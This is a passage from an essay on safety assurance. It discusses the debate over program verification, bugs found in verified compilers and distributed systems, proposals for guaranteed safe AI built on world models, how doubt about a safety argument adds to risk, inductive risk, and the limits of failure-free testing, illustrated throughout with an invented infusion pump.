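Many of them denied holding it. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man and called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims in print. Hoare had written that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. When Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence, he accidentally left out the words "in any given environment". After a reader complained, Barwise replied that the words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either a program's physical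 surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Bevier, Smith and Young argued against a sharp division between algorithms and executable programs. Engineers can model a computer down to its logic gates, and a physical gate differs very little from its mathematical counterpart. In their view, anyone who denied that people can learn about the machine from such a model would also have to deny that physics is possible. They regarded verification as a physical science, which aims at accurate predictions rather than mathematical certainty. Barwise thought this conceded too much. He argued that verification is a branch of applied mathematics, in which a theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits. He thought models of computers fit better than most because people built the machines and know how they work.

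*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, briefly answers the claim that nobody can ever verify a real program. It points out that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification may be logically equivalent to "true". Such a specification rules nothing out, so a one-line proof shows that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the claim, but it also shows that the word "verified" means little to a reader who has not seen the specification.

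Fetzer was right that no theorem entails anything about a physical machine without a premise about the machine, and most of the critics accepted this. But it does not justify pessimism about verification. A proof that depends on a processor adding correctly gives much better grounds for confidence than thousands of unverified lines of code, though neither gives certainty. Fetzer's objection applies equally to both, and to the calculations behind every bridge, so it can't help a reviewer decide which doubts are serious. Fetzer later wrote that the aim had been only to stop people from pursuing verification in the false belief that it guarantees performance, and in that form the thesis is correct and fairly modest.

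Barwise worried more about a computer's users and surroundings than about its circuits. Many so-called bugs are situations that the designers did not foresee. A model of a user might have to include what she believes about the program and how quickly she can move a mouse, and he wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The nurse who hears only the battery alarm is an example of this problem.

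### Where the bugs were

Two groups of researchers looked for faults in verified software and recorded where they found them.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault. They designed Csmith to avoid all 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, because two compilers can disagree about those without either being wrong.

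"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The testing found eight bugs that produced wrong code in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct. Six were in the front end, which had not been verified. One of these made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. The other two arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the faulty instructions.

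The researchers designed Csmith mainly to test the middle part of a compiler, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They found bugs there in every compiler they tested except CompCert, where about six years of processor time revealed none. This is good evidence for the proof, since the same method had succeeded on all the other compilers. The evidence covers only the programs that Csmith could generate, which at the time had no recursion, text strings or floating-point numbers.

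Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, even when messages arrive late or a computer fails. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and caused disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

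| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified program to the network and disk (the "shim layer") | 11 | Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification | 2 | The researchers disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification |
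| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood |
| The protocols for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

Chapar shows how a system with a valid proof can still fail its clients. Its developers said that it guarantees consistency if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They were right, but clients could still receive wrong data when the network violated that assumption.

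IronFleet's developers denied that the gap in their specification was a bug. They and the researchers had different understandings of "linearizability", the property that the specification was meant to express. Since two groups of experts can interpret one specification differently, a hospital and a pump manufacturer can certainly do so too.

Paulson concludes from evidence of this sort that people do not find bugs in verified code, which is nearly true. One exception, among the 11 shim-layer bugs, was a crash in a function generated from verified code in Verdi. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing the requests that computer had missed. The crash did not contradict the theorem, because the proof did not cover memory use.

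For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems of the same general type. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is still impressive given that they specifically searched for them.

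The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so a reviewer with limited time should probably start with them. The study can't show that they matter more than the physical machine, which was Fetzer's concern, because the researchers excluded hardware and operating system faults.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious recent plan for using formal proof comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems, and want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

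- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven bound on the probability that it does not.

The goal is to prove what McCarthy calls perlocutionary specifications, which concern how a system's outputs affect people. A verifier needs a world model to check these, because without one it can check only how outputs relate to inputs.

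How hard it is to model the world well enough for a proof depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs to cover little more than the machine. They also suggest an AI system that rejects any sequence someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model for that system has to describe how molecular structure causes disease.

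Nobody can deduce such a model from first principles. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data. A proof about the invented pump would likewise depend on data about its tubing. Even if the verifier's reasoning is entirely deductive, the support for its main premise is inductive.

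They discuss a closely related objection, that the world may be too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough model. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

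(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37%. The formula is a good way to include doubt about the model in the conclusion, but the only way to estimate ε is from past experience of how often the model has been wrong. That experience may not cover the new situations that a powerful AI system creates.

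Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is for the model to give a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of them occurs. This avoids guessing how likely each behaviour is, but the set still has to include what people actually do. If the modellers make the set very broad to ensure this, the verifier may be unable to prove that any useful system is safe.

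A less convincing reply is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate enough world models must be possible. But a system could predict the results of its own plan well without anyone having a model that covers every way it might do harm, just as a burglar needs to know only one way into a building while its guards need to know them all. People would also need to be able to check the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

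The best reply from proponents of formal proof is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This argument has the same limit as the one for side-claims, because stating a premise does not provide evidence for it. Proponents also suggest limiting the damage from a false premise by monitoring the system in use and switching it off when events contradict the model. Where switching it off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a simpler backup system would take over.

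In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. Proofs that took less work would make the verifier more practical, but they would not provide evidence that a world model is accurate.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse, correcting both as they gain experience. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that this kind of simplification introduces. Such measurements might help to quantify part of ε. The proposal as a whole is still a research programme.

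In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) draws on 163 works to review the safety of world models that AI systems use for planning and control. Yu concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to establish safety. Mistakes in what a system observes, remembers or does can still lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the system updates itself. Yu finds that researchers still need measurements that connect a model's behaviour with the safety of the whole system in operation.

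## How a gap in an argument becomes a risk

Even a careful safety case may be wrong, and the people who rely on it bear the consequences. Engineers can include the chance that the case is wrong in their estimate of a system's risk. For a system that should almost never fail, that chance can easily be the largest part of the estimate.

### Risk from the pump and doubt about its safety case

Suppose the clamp in the invented infusion pump jams open once in ten million door openings. The manufacturer knows this, cannot improve the clamp at a reasonable cost, and gives the figure in its safety case. This is a residual risk in the system because engineers found the hazard and reduced it but did not eliminate it.

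Now suppose the engineers tested the clamps only with clean tubing, and one of them wonders whether dried sugar solution could keep a clamp from closing. If nobody investigates, this is a residual doubt about the argument. The doubt may be groundless, but if sugar does jam the clamps, they fail more often than once in ten million openings, and patients face a danger that the manufacturer's figure leaves out. Since the manufacturer doesn't know whether this happens, it should raise its estimate of the residual risk.

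The risk a doubt adds depends on how likely the doubt is to be right and how much harm would follow if it were. A doubt about the date on a test report, for example, may well be right but add almost no risk, because a wrong date is unlikely to cause much harm.

Assessors who use Assurance 2.0 first judge whether an argument is sound while ignoring its residual doubts. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) justify this by arguing that the risks from those doubts are insignificant. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they accept an obligation to show, for each doubt, that the likelihood of being wrong to ignore it, combined with the worst possible consequence, falls below some threshold.

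### Chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether an air bubble enters a particular patient's line tonight is an aleatoric uncertainty because it depends on chance. The manufacturer may also not know whether the detector can sense a bubble in a milky drug, and that uncertainty is epistemic because the design already determines the answer.

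An afternoon of tests would probably show whether the detector can sense bubbles in milky drugs. Testing cannot show whether a bubble will enter the line tonight, although a better line might let in fewer bubbles. The two kinds of uncertainty also lead to different patterns of harm. Chance failures affect scattered pumps, but if the detector cannot sense bubbles in milky drugs, every pump of that design has the same weakness.

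Software makes the distinction less obvious. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall that some software experts once refused to apply probability to programs, because a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. But nobody knows in advance which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise, and a failure rate expresses this uncertainty. Assessors may also be uncertain whether they have the failure rate right. Bloomfield and colleagues treat all probabilities as degrees of belief, so they can express both kinds of uncertainty on one scale.

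Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty, we can be 95% confident in the forecast. We could have the same confidence in a forecast that is itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun. Likewise, an engineer can be 95% confident that a pump fails less than once in a million hours.

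### Where the doubt comes from

Barrett and colleagues sort residual doubts into four categories, three of which they take from Bloomfield and Rushby. The table gives an example of each from the invented pump.

| Source of doubt | What may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The subclaims could all be true and the claim false | Controlling three hazards does not rule out toxic tubing |
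| Evidence | The evidence may be less reliable than it looks | A program that searches code for errors gave 200 warnings, and engineers dismissed them all as false alarms |
| Interior steps | A step is valid, but one of its conditions may not hold in this case | The calculation that the battery lasts 30 minutes assumes it can deliver all its remaining energy, and an old battery may not |
| Context | Something outside the developer's control may differ or change | Hospitals start sending patients home with the pump, where no nurse can hear the alarms |

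Bloomfield and Rushby use the evidence category mainly for small concerns that recur, because assessors have already weighed each item of evidence by this stage. Each of the 200 warnings was probably a false alarm, but if engineers wrongly dismissed one in a hundred, the software still contains about two real errors.

Doubts about interior steps need more care. Bloomfield and Rushby will sometimes accept such a doubt as residual if the only problem is an unconvincing written justification for the step. If assessors suspect that the step is wrong, they have to investigate it.

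Bloomfield and Rushby derive their three categories from what it takes for a top claim to be false. If every step is deductive and every premise is true, the claim has to be true. A false claim therefore means that a step was not deductive, that some evidence was misleading, or that an interior step did not apply. The probability that at least one of these happened cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

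P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

If the manufacturer puts these at 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, it can be at least 99% confident in the claim. But the inequality only helps if the manufacturer has identified all the doubts, and in the invented example nobody thought of the tubing.

By the same reasoning, doubts about context are not a further way for a claim to be false. If the case has a premise that a nurse is within earshot, sending patients home makes that premise false. If no premise mentions nurses, the step was never deductive. Barrett and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but the extra category is useful because it prompts people to look beyond the pump, and to keep looking after approval, when a true premise may become false.

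### Good processes and reliable software

Much of the doubt in a modern safety case concerns software. An aviation authority may want a critical function to fail no more than once in a billion flying hours, but statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate no lower than about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Standards such as DO-178B for aircraft software and IEC 61508 for industrial control systems therefore focus on the development process, and require more rigor for more critical software.

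Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, argue that there is a large "inductive gap" between the quality of the process and the integrity of the software (how reliably it performs its safety functions). Good tools and methods do not necessarily produce a low failure rate. They cite McDermid, who thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes lead to fewer failures, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. DO-178B itself warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level of rigour.

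According to Habli and colleagues, the standards replace a question about aleatoric uncertainty (how often will the software fail?) with one about epistemic uncertainty (how confident are people in it?). Someone then has to justify the claim that a given level of confidence is enough for a given failure rate. Habli and colleagues propose connecting the two with an explicit argument about the product.

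The invented pump shows why this might help. Its programmers may have reviewed all their code and tested every line, and their records are good evidence that the software meets its specification. The records do not show that a nurse will hear the air alarm when the battery is low. An argument about the product would have to include that claim, and somebody would have to test the two alarms together to support it. Such an argument narrows the gap but does not close it, because even a reviewer who is 99% confident in it still does not have a failure rate for the pump.

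### Why doubt belongs in the risk estimate

The argument for counting doubt as risk has four premises:

1. The top claim of a safety case may be false even if all the premises are true.
2. In some of the situations where it is false, the system harms people.
3. If people accept the claim, they will use the system and expose themselves or others to that harm.
4. A risk estimate should include all the harm to be expected from using the system.

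So the estimate should include the harm to be expected in the situations where the claim is false.

The first premise is true of any case with an inductive step. A fully deductive case may have a false premise, which has the same effect.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example of the second premise. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the device, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The designers understood the physics well and knew how high the stakes were.

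Because of the third premise, doubts about a pump don't matter while it stays in a warehouse. For the same reason, a hospital can limit the risk by starting with ten pumps instead of a thousand, which exposes far fewer patients to an unknown fault.

Someone could reject the fourth premise and define risk to include only known failures with measured rates. A risk estimate based on that definition would be useful for comparing clamps, but a patient who wants to know how dangerous the pump is needs one that includes the manufacturer's possible mistakes.

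### The formula

Let P_ok be the probability that the safety argument is sound, R_ok the risk if it is sound, and R_not-ok the average risk if it is not. The total risk is

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok.

This is a weighted average of the two risks. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so R_not-ok must cover harmless flaws as well as dangerous ones. Suppose nine flaws in ten make no difference, and the tenth raises the risk to one serious injury per 10,000 hours. R_not-ok is then about one per 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour.

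Suppose the manufacturer claims a risk of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one serious injury in a billion hours, and is 99% confident in its argument. Then

R = 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The total is about a hundred times the claimed risk, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The next table shows how the total changes with confidence.

| Confidence in the argument | Total risk per hour | Multiple of the claimed risk |
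|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| 99.999% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 |

Doubt about the argument contributes more to the total risk than the claimed risk does until confidence reaches about 99.99%. At 99% confidence, a better clamp that eliminated the claimed risk would lower the total risk by only about 1%. The manufacturer would do much better to spend the money checking its argument, or on safeguards that would still work if the argument were wrong.

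The doubt matters so much here because the claimed risk is low. If the manufacturer claimed a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a flaw would raise it to 10⁻⁴, a 1% doubt would increase the total risk by only 9%.

The total is an average over possibilities and can poorly predict what will happen. Suppose hospitals run the pumps for 50 million hours a year. They should expect one serious injury in twenty years if the argument is sound, but 500 a year if it is unsound and the risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The average is about five a year, which matches neither possibility. In the bad case, hospitals would probably notice within weeks and withdraw the pumps, so the actual harm would be less than calculated. Withdrawal would come too late for a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

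Bloomfield and Rushby use a simpler version of the formula when the top claim is that a system has no faults that could lead to a critical failure. If the claim is true, such failures cannot happen, so R_ok is zero and the whole risk is (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok. They apply this to early nuclear regulation. Regulators in effect gave no credit for confidence that a protection system was free of such faults, and typically wanted tests to show that it failed on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). If regulators had accepted 90% confidence that the system was free of such faults, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same figure.

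Aviation regulators seem to assume instead that a faulty system will certainly fail, which sets R_not-ok to 1. To meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a manufacturer would then need to be 99.9999999% confident that there were no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "completely implausible" and explain the good safety record of airliners with a different model that accounts for flights without failures.

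### Arguments about very unlikely catastrophes

Ord and colleagues apply the same formula to disasters that could kill billions of people. Suppose a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability rises to just over one in a million.

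Some evidence suggests that one in a thousand is not too pessimistic an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as leading ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose, even though staff know that a mistake could kill. Neither figure measures errors in safety cases, which people may check more carefully. But a safety case contains many more steps than a dose calculation, so anyone who is 99.99% confident that a safety case is sound should have a good explanation for that confidence.

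Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva. Their example of a proven flaw comes from the safety argument for another accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that the American collider might produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. An analysis from 1999 put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated annual probability of disaster.

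The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and arrived at a probability below 10⁻¹² per year. The episode only partly supports Ord and colleagues. Experts had missed a serious flaw, but correcting it made the collider look safer. The chance that an argument is flawed can be far greater than the chance that a flaw leads to disaster.

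Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an estimate of one in a billion is likely to increase it, because almost any other value would be higher. They accept that, in general, doubt is as likely to reduce an estimate as to increase it. They also consider whether their own reasoning is wrong, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right would have to raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

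A more serious worry is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer also limits what critics of the invented pump can demand. A doubt about sugar on the clamp belongs in the estimate because there is a mechanism behind it. A general doubt that something might be wrong gives a hospital no reason to prefer its old pumps, since the same doubt applies to them.

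### If nobody knows R_not-ok

The formula needs a value for R_not-ok, and the manufacturer may have no good way to estimate one, because it only has data on the pump it believes it has built. If its argument is wrong, the actual pump may behave differently. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can assess the risk for some doubts, such as whether more sensors will fail than a system can tolerate. They are less hopeful about assessing the risk from wrongly dismissed code checker warnings, because an undiscovered software error could do almost anything.

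Experts can spread their belief over a range of failure probabilities instead of choosing a single value. Bloomfield and colleagues model this with a curve that has a long tail towards high values. In their example, the most likely probability of failure is 0.003 per demand. If the experts are fairly sure of this, the average over the whole curve is 0.004. If they are much less sure, the average rises to 0.01, although the most likely value is still 0.003. The average rises because a true value ten times higher than 0.003 would add 0.027 to the failure probability, while one ten times lower would subtract only 0.0027.

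The same researchers asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The main group were about 90% confident that the probability of failure was below 0.01 per demand, yet their average for that probability was about 0.01. One small exercise cannot establish how experts think in general, but it shows that people can be quite confident that the probability of failure is below a limit while their own beliefs imply an average no better than that limit.

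Many experts would not want to draw a whole curve. They may only be willing to say that they are 99% confident that the pump's clamp fails on at most one demand in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues work out the most pessimistic conclusion that is consistent with such a statement. Let y be the claimed limit and x the doubt. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false, so that the clamp fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then

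(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.001, this is 0.01099. So 99% confidence in a rate of one failure per 1,000 demands supports a claim of only about one failure per 91 demands.

This bound is hard to lower without reducing the doubt. Even if the experts thought there was a 50% chance that the clamp would never fail, the bound would only fall to about 0.0105. A more common approach is to argue for a stricter limit than the system needs. Experts who need to support one failure in 1,000 demands might collect evidence for one in 10,000, and hope that the margin makes up for their doubt. By the formula, they would still need to be 99.91% confident in the stricter limit. Supporting one failure in 100,000 would take more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any real expert would claim that much, or that anyone would believe an expert who did.

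The bound is safe but often too pessimistic to be useful. It allows for a clamp that fails every time, and such a clamp would have failed every bench test. If the engineers could show that their limit was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the worst value would be 0.1 instead of 1, and the bound would fall from 0.011 to about 0.002. They would then have to defend the factor of 100, which Bloomfield and colleagues warn is harder than defending the worst case.

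Reviewers can also work backwards, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. If a hospital will accept a total risk of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the manufacturer claims 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, R_not-ok can be at most about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Reviewers can then ask whether there is good reason to believe that the pump would be at least that safe if the argument were flawed, without needing an exact value for R_not-ok. A simple mechanical flow limiter that worked regardless of the clamp and the software might provide such a reason.

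None of these methods works well for hazards that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues examine a safety case for an AI model in which the developer promises to detect new kinds of cyberattack within a day of their appearance. If reviewers doubt this promise, they need to estimate how much harm an undetected attack would do, but the developer proposed monitoring because nobody could foresee such attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to limit and recover from harm of any kind.

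*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on expert judgement. People have to use them anyway, because doing nothing while waiting for better numbers is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a rough value for R_not-ok, but not to trust the result to two decimal places. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to assuming that a flawed argument would add no risk, which is usually the least plausible assumption.

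### How much evidence is enough

The formula gives a risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Philosophers have debated this question since the 1950s as the problem of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make moral judgements as part of doing science, because their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

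Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. One example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. How serious an error would be depends on whether the vaccine is intended for children or pet monkeys, which the hypothesis does not specify. A scientist who accepted it would have to choose a standard of evidence without knowing the consequences of being wrong.

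Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 99%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, so the same problem comes back. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it. This seems right, since a person can be fairly sure of rain without first deciding exactly how sure. But an assessor who writes "99%" in a safety case still has to decide when to stop investigating, and should probably investigate longer for a drug pump than for a belt buckle.

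Jeffrey uses a frozen lake to illustrate the separation of probability from action. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike a soaking. On an arbitrary scale, skating then has an expected value of 4 − 1 = 3 and staying on the bank has a value of 0, so she should skate. If her belief about the ice is the same but a soaking would be ten times as bad, the expected value of skating is 4 − 10 = −6, and she should stay on the bank.

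Jeffrey's reply is harder to apply when the hypothesis is the top claim of a safety case. The claim that a pump is acceptably safe for hospital wards already specifies the action and the setting, so the people assessing it know the possible consequences of a mistake. The word "acceptably" also requires a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which cannot be derived from a probability. And a nurse who is less confident in a pump cannot partly connect a patient to it, the way a less confident gambler can place a smaller bet. Jeffrey makes the same point about the skater, who cannot choose to fall only partway through the ice.

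Safety engineers can still partly follow Jeffrey by dividing the work. The manufacturer's analysts report P_ok, R_ok and a range for R_not-ok, and a regulator decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. This keeps the decision away from people who may profit from it.

Assurance 2.0 makes the division difficult because assessors accept claims long before anyone decides whether to deploy the system. Once they judge the evidence for a claim weighty enough, they treat the claim as true in the rest of the logical argument. This is acceptance in Rudner's sense, so the standard of evidence should depend on what would happen if the claim were false. As Barrett and colleagues note, Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how weighty the evidence has to be, presumably because the answer varies with how critical the system is. An assessor should therefore demand more evidence that the clamp closes than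 that the display is readable in sunlight, even though the diagram shows both claims as identical ovals.

The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that scientists make similar judgements at earlier stages, for example when a pathologist classifies a borderline tissue sample as cancerous or not. The engineers who test the clamp face the same problem if it closes but lets a few drops through. Suppose this happens in three of 1,000 tests and nothing leaks in the rest. Engineers who count the three as passes will report no failures, and a regulator who sees only that number can't correct for their leniency. If the engineers instead report between zero and three failures and describe the drops, the regulator can decide how much a few drops matter.

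## What testing without failures can establish

Engineers often support a claim about a low failure rate by running a system for a long time without failure. This is the standard inductive argument in safety assurance. For example, a pump that worked for the last 10,000 hours will probably work for the next hour. Given a few assumptions, statisticians can calculate how strong the argument is, and it is very weak by itself for the failure rates that aviation requires.

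### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Divide a test of T hours into n very short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

If the invented infusion pump fails once in 1,000 hours on average, it has a 37% chance of surviving a 1,000-hour test, so passing is poor evidence that the pump fails less often than that. It has only a 5% chance of surviving a 3,000-hour test.

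A system with a constant failure rate λ has probability e^(−λT) of completing a test of length T without failure. This probability is 0.05 when λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, so statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper confidence bound on λ.

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to support this rate. That would take one unit 342,000 years, or a thousand units 342 years.

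The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at least a 95% chance of failing the test. It is not the probability that a system that passed has a rate below the bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both. Suppose 99 of a supplier's 100 clamp designs have a failure rate just above the bound, and one never fails. The good design passes the test, but so do about five of the bad ones, so a design that passes has only about a 17% chance of being the good one. Most people want to know this second kind of probability, and to calculate it, engineers have to include what they believed before the test.

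### Even odds

Engineers using Bayesian statistics start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. After T hours without failure, they multiply the weight of each rate λ by e^(−λT), the chance that a system with that rate would survive that long, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what somebody with no other information should conclude. They represent ignorance by giving every possible rate the same weight. After the test and the rescaling, the weight of each rate is Te^(−λT). The probability of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over these weights:

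∫ e^(−λt) · Te^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t), where λ runs from 0 to infinity.

If t equals T, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for n hours without failing has an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has one chance in 1,001 of running for a further million hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic. It makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as likely as one between 0 and 1, which no engineer believes about a pump that reaches the test bench. But even with more realistic priors, a short test without failures adds little confidence that a system will last much longer. In another example, an observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. With one prior that gives this result, the observer must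 already be 46% confident before the test, which adds only the last four percentage points.

### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

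Testers can sometimes run a system faster than it would run in use. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 months. But a flight control system already receives ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its computer's capacity, so testers can do little to speed it up.

Another idea is to keep repairing the software and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and less than 0.1% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each repair improves the program less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a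 third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

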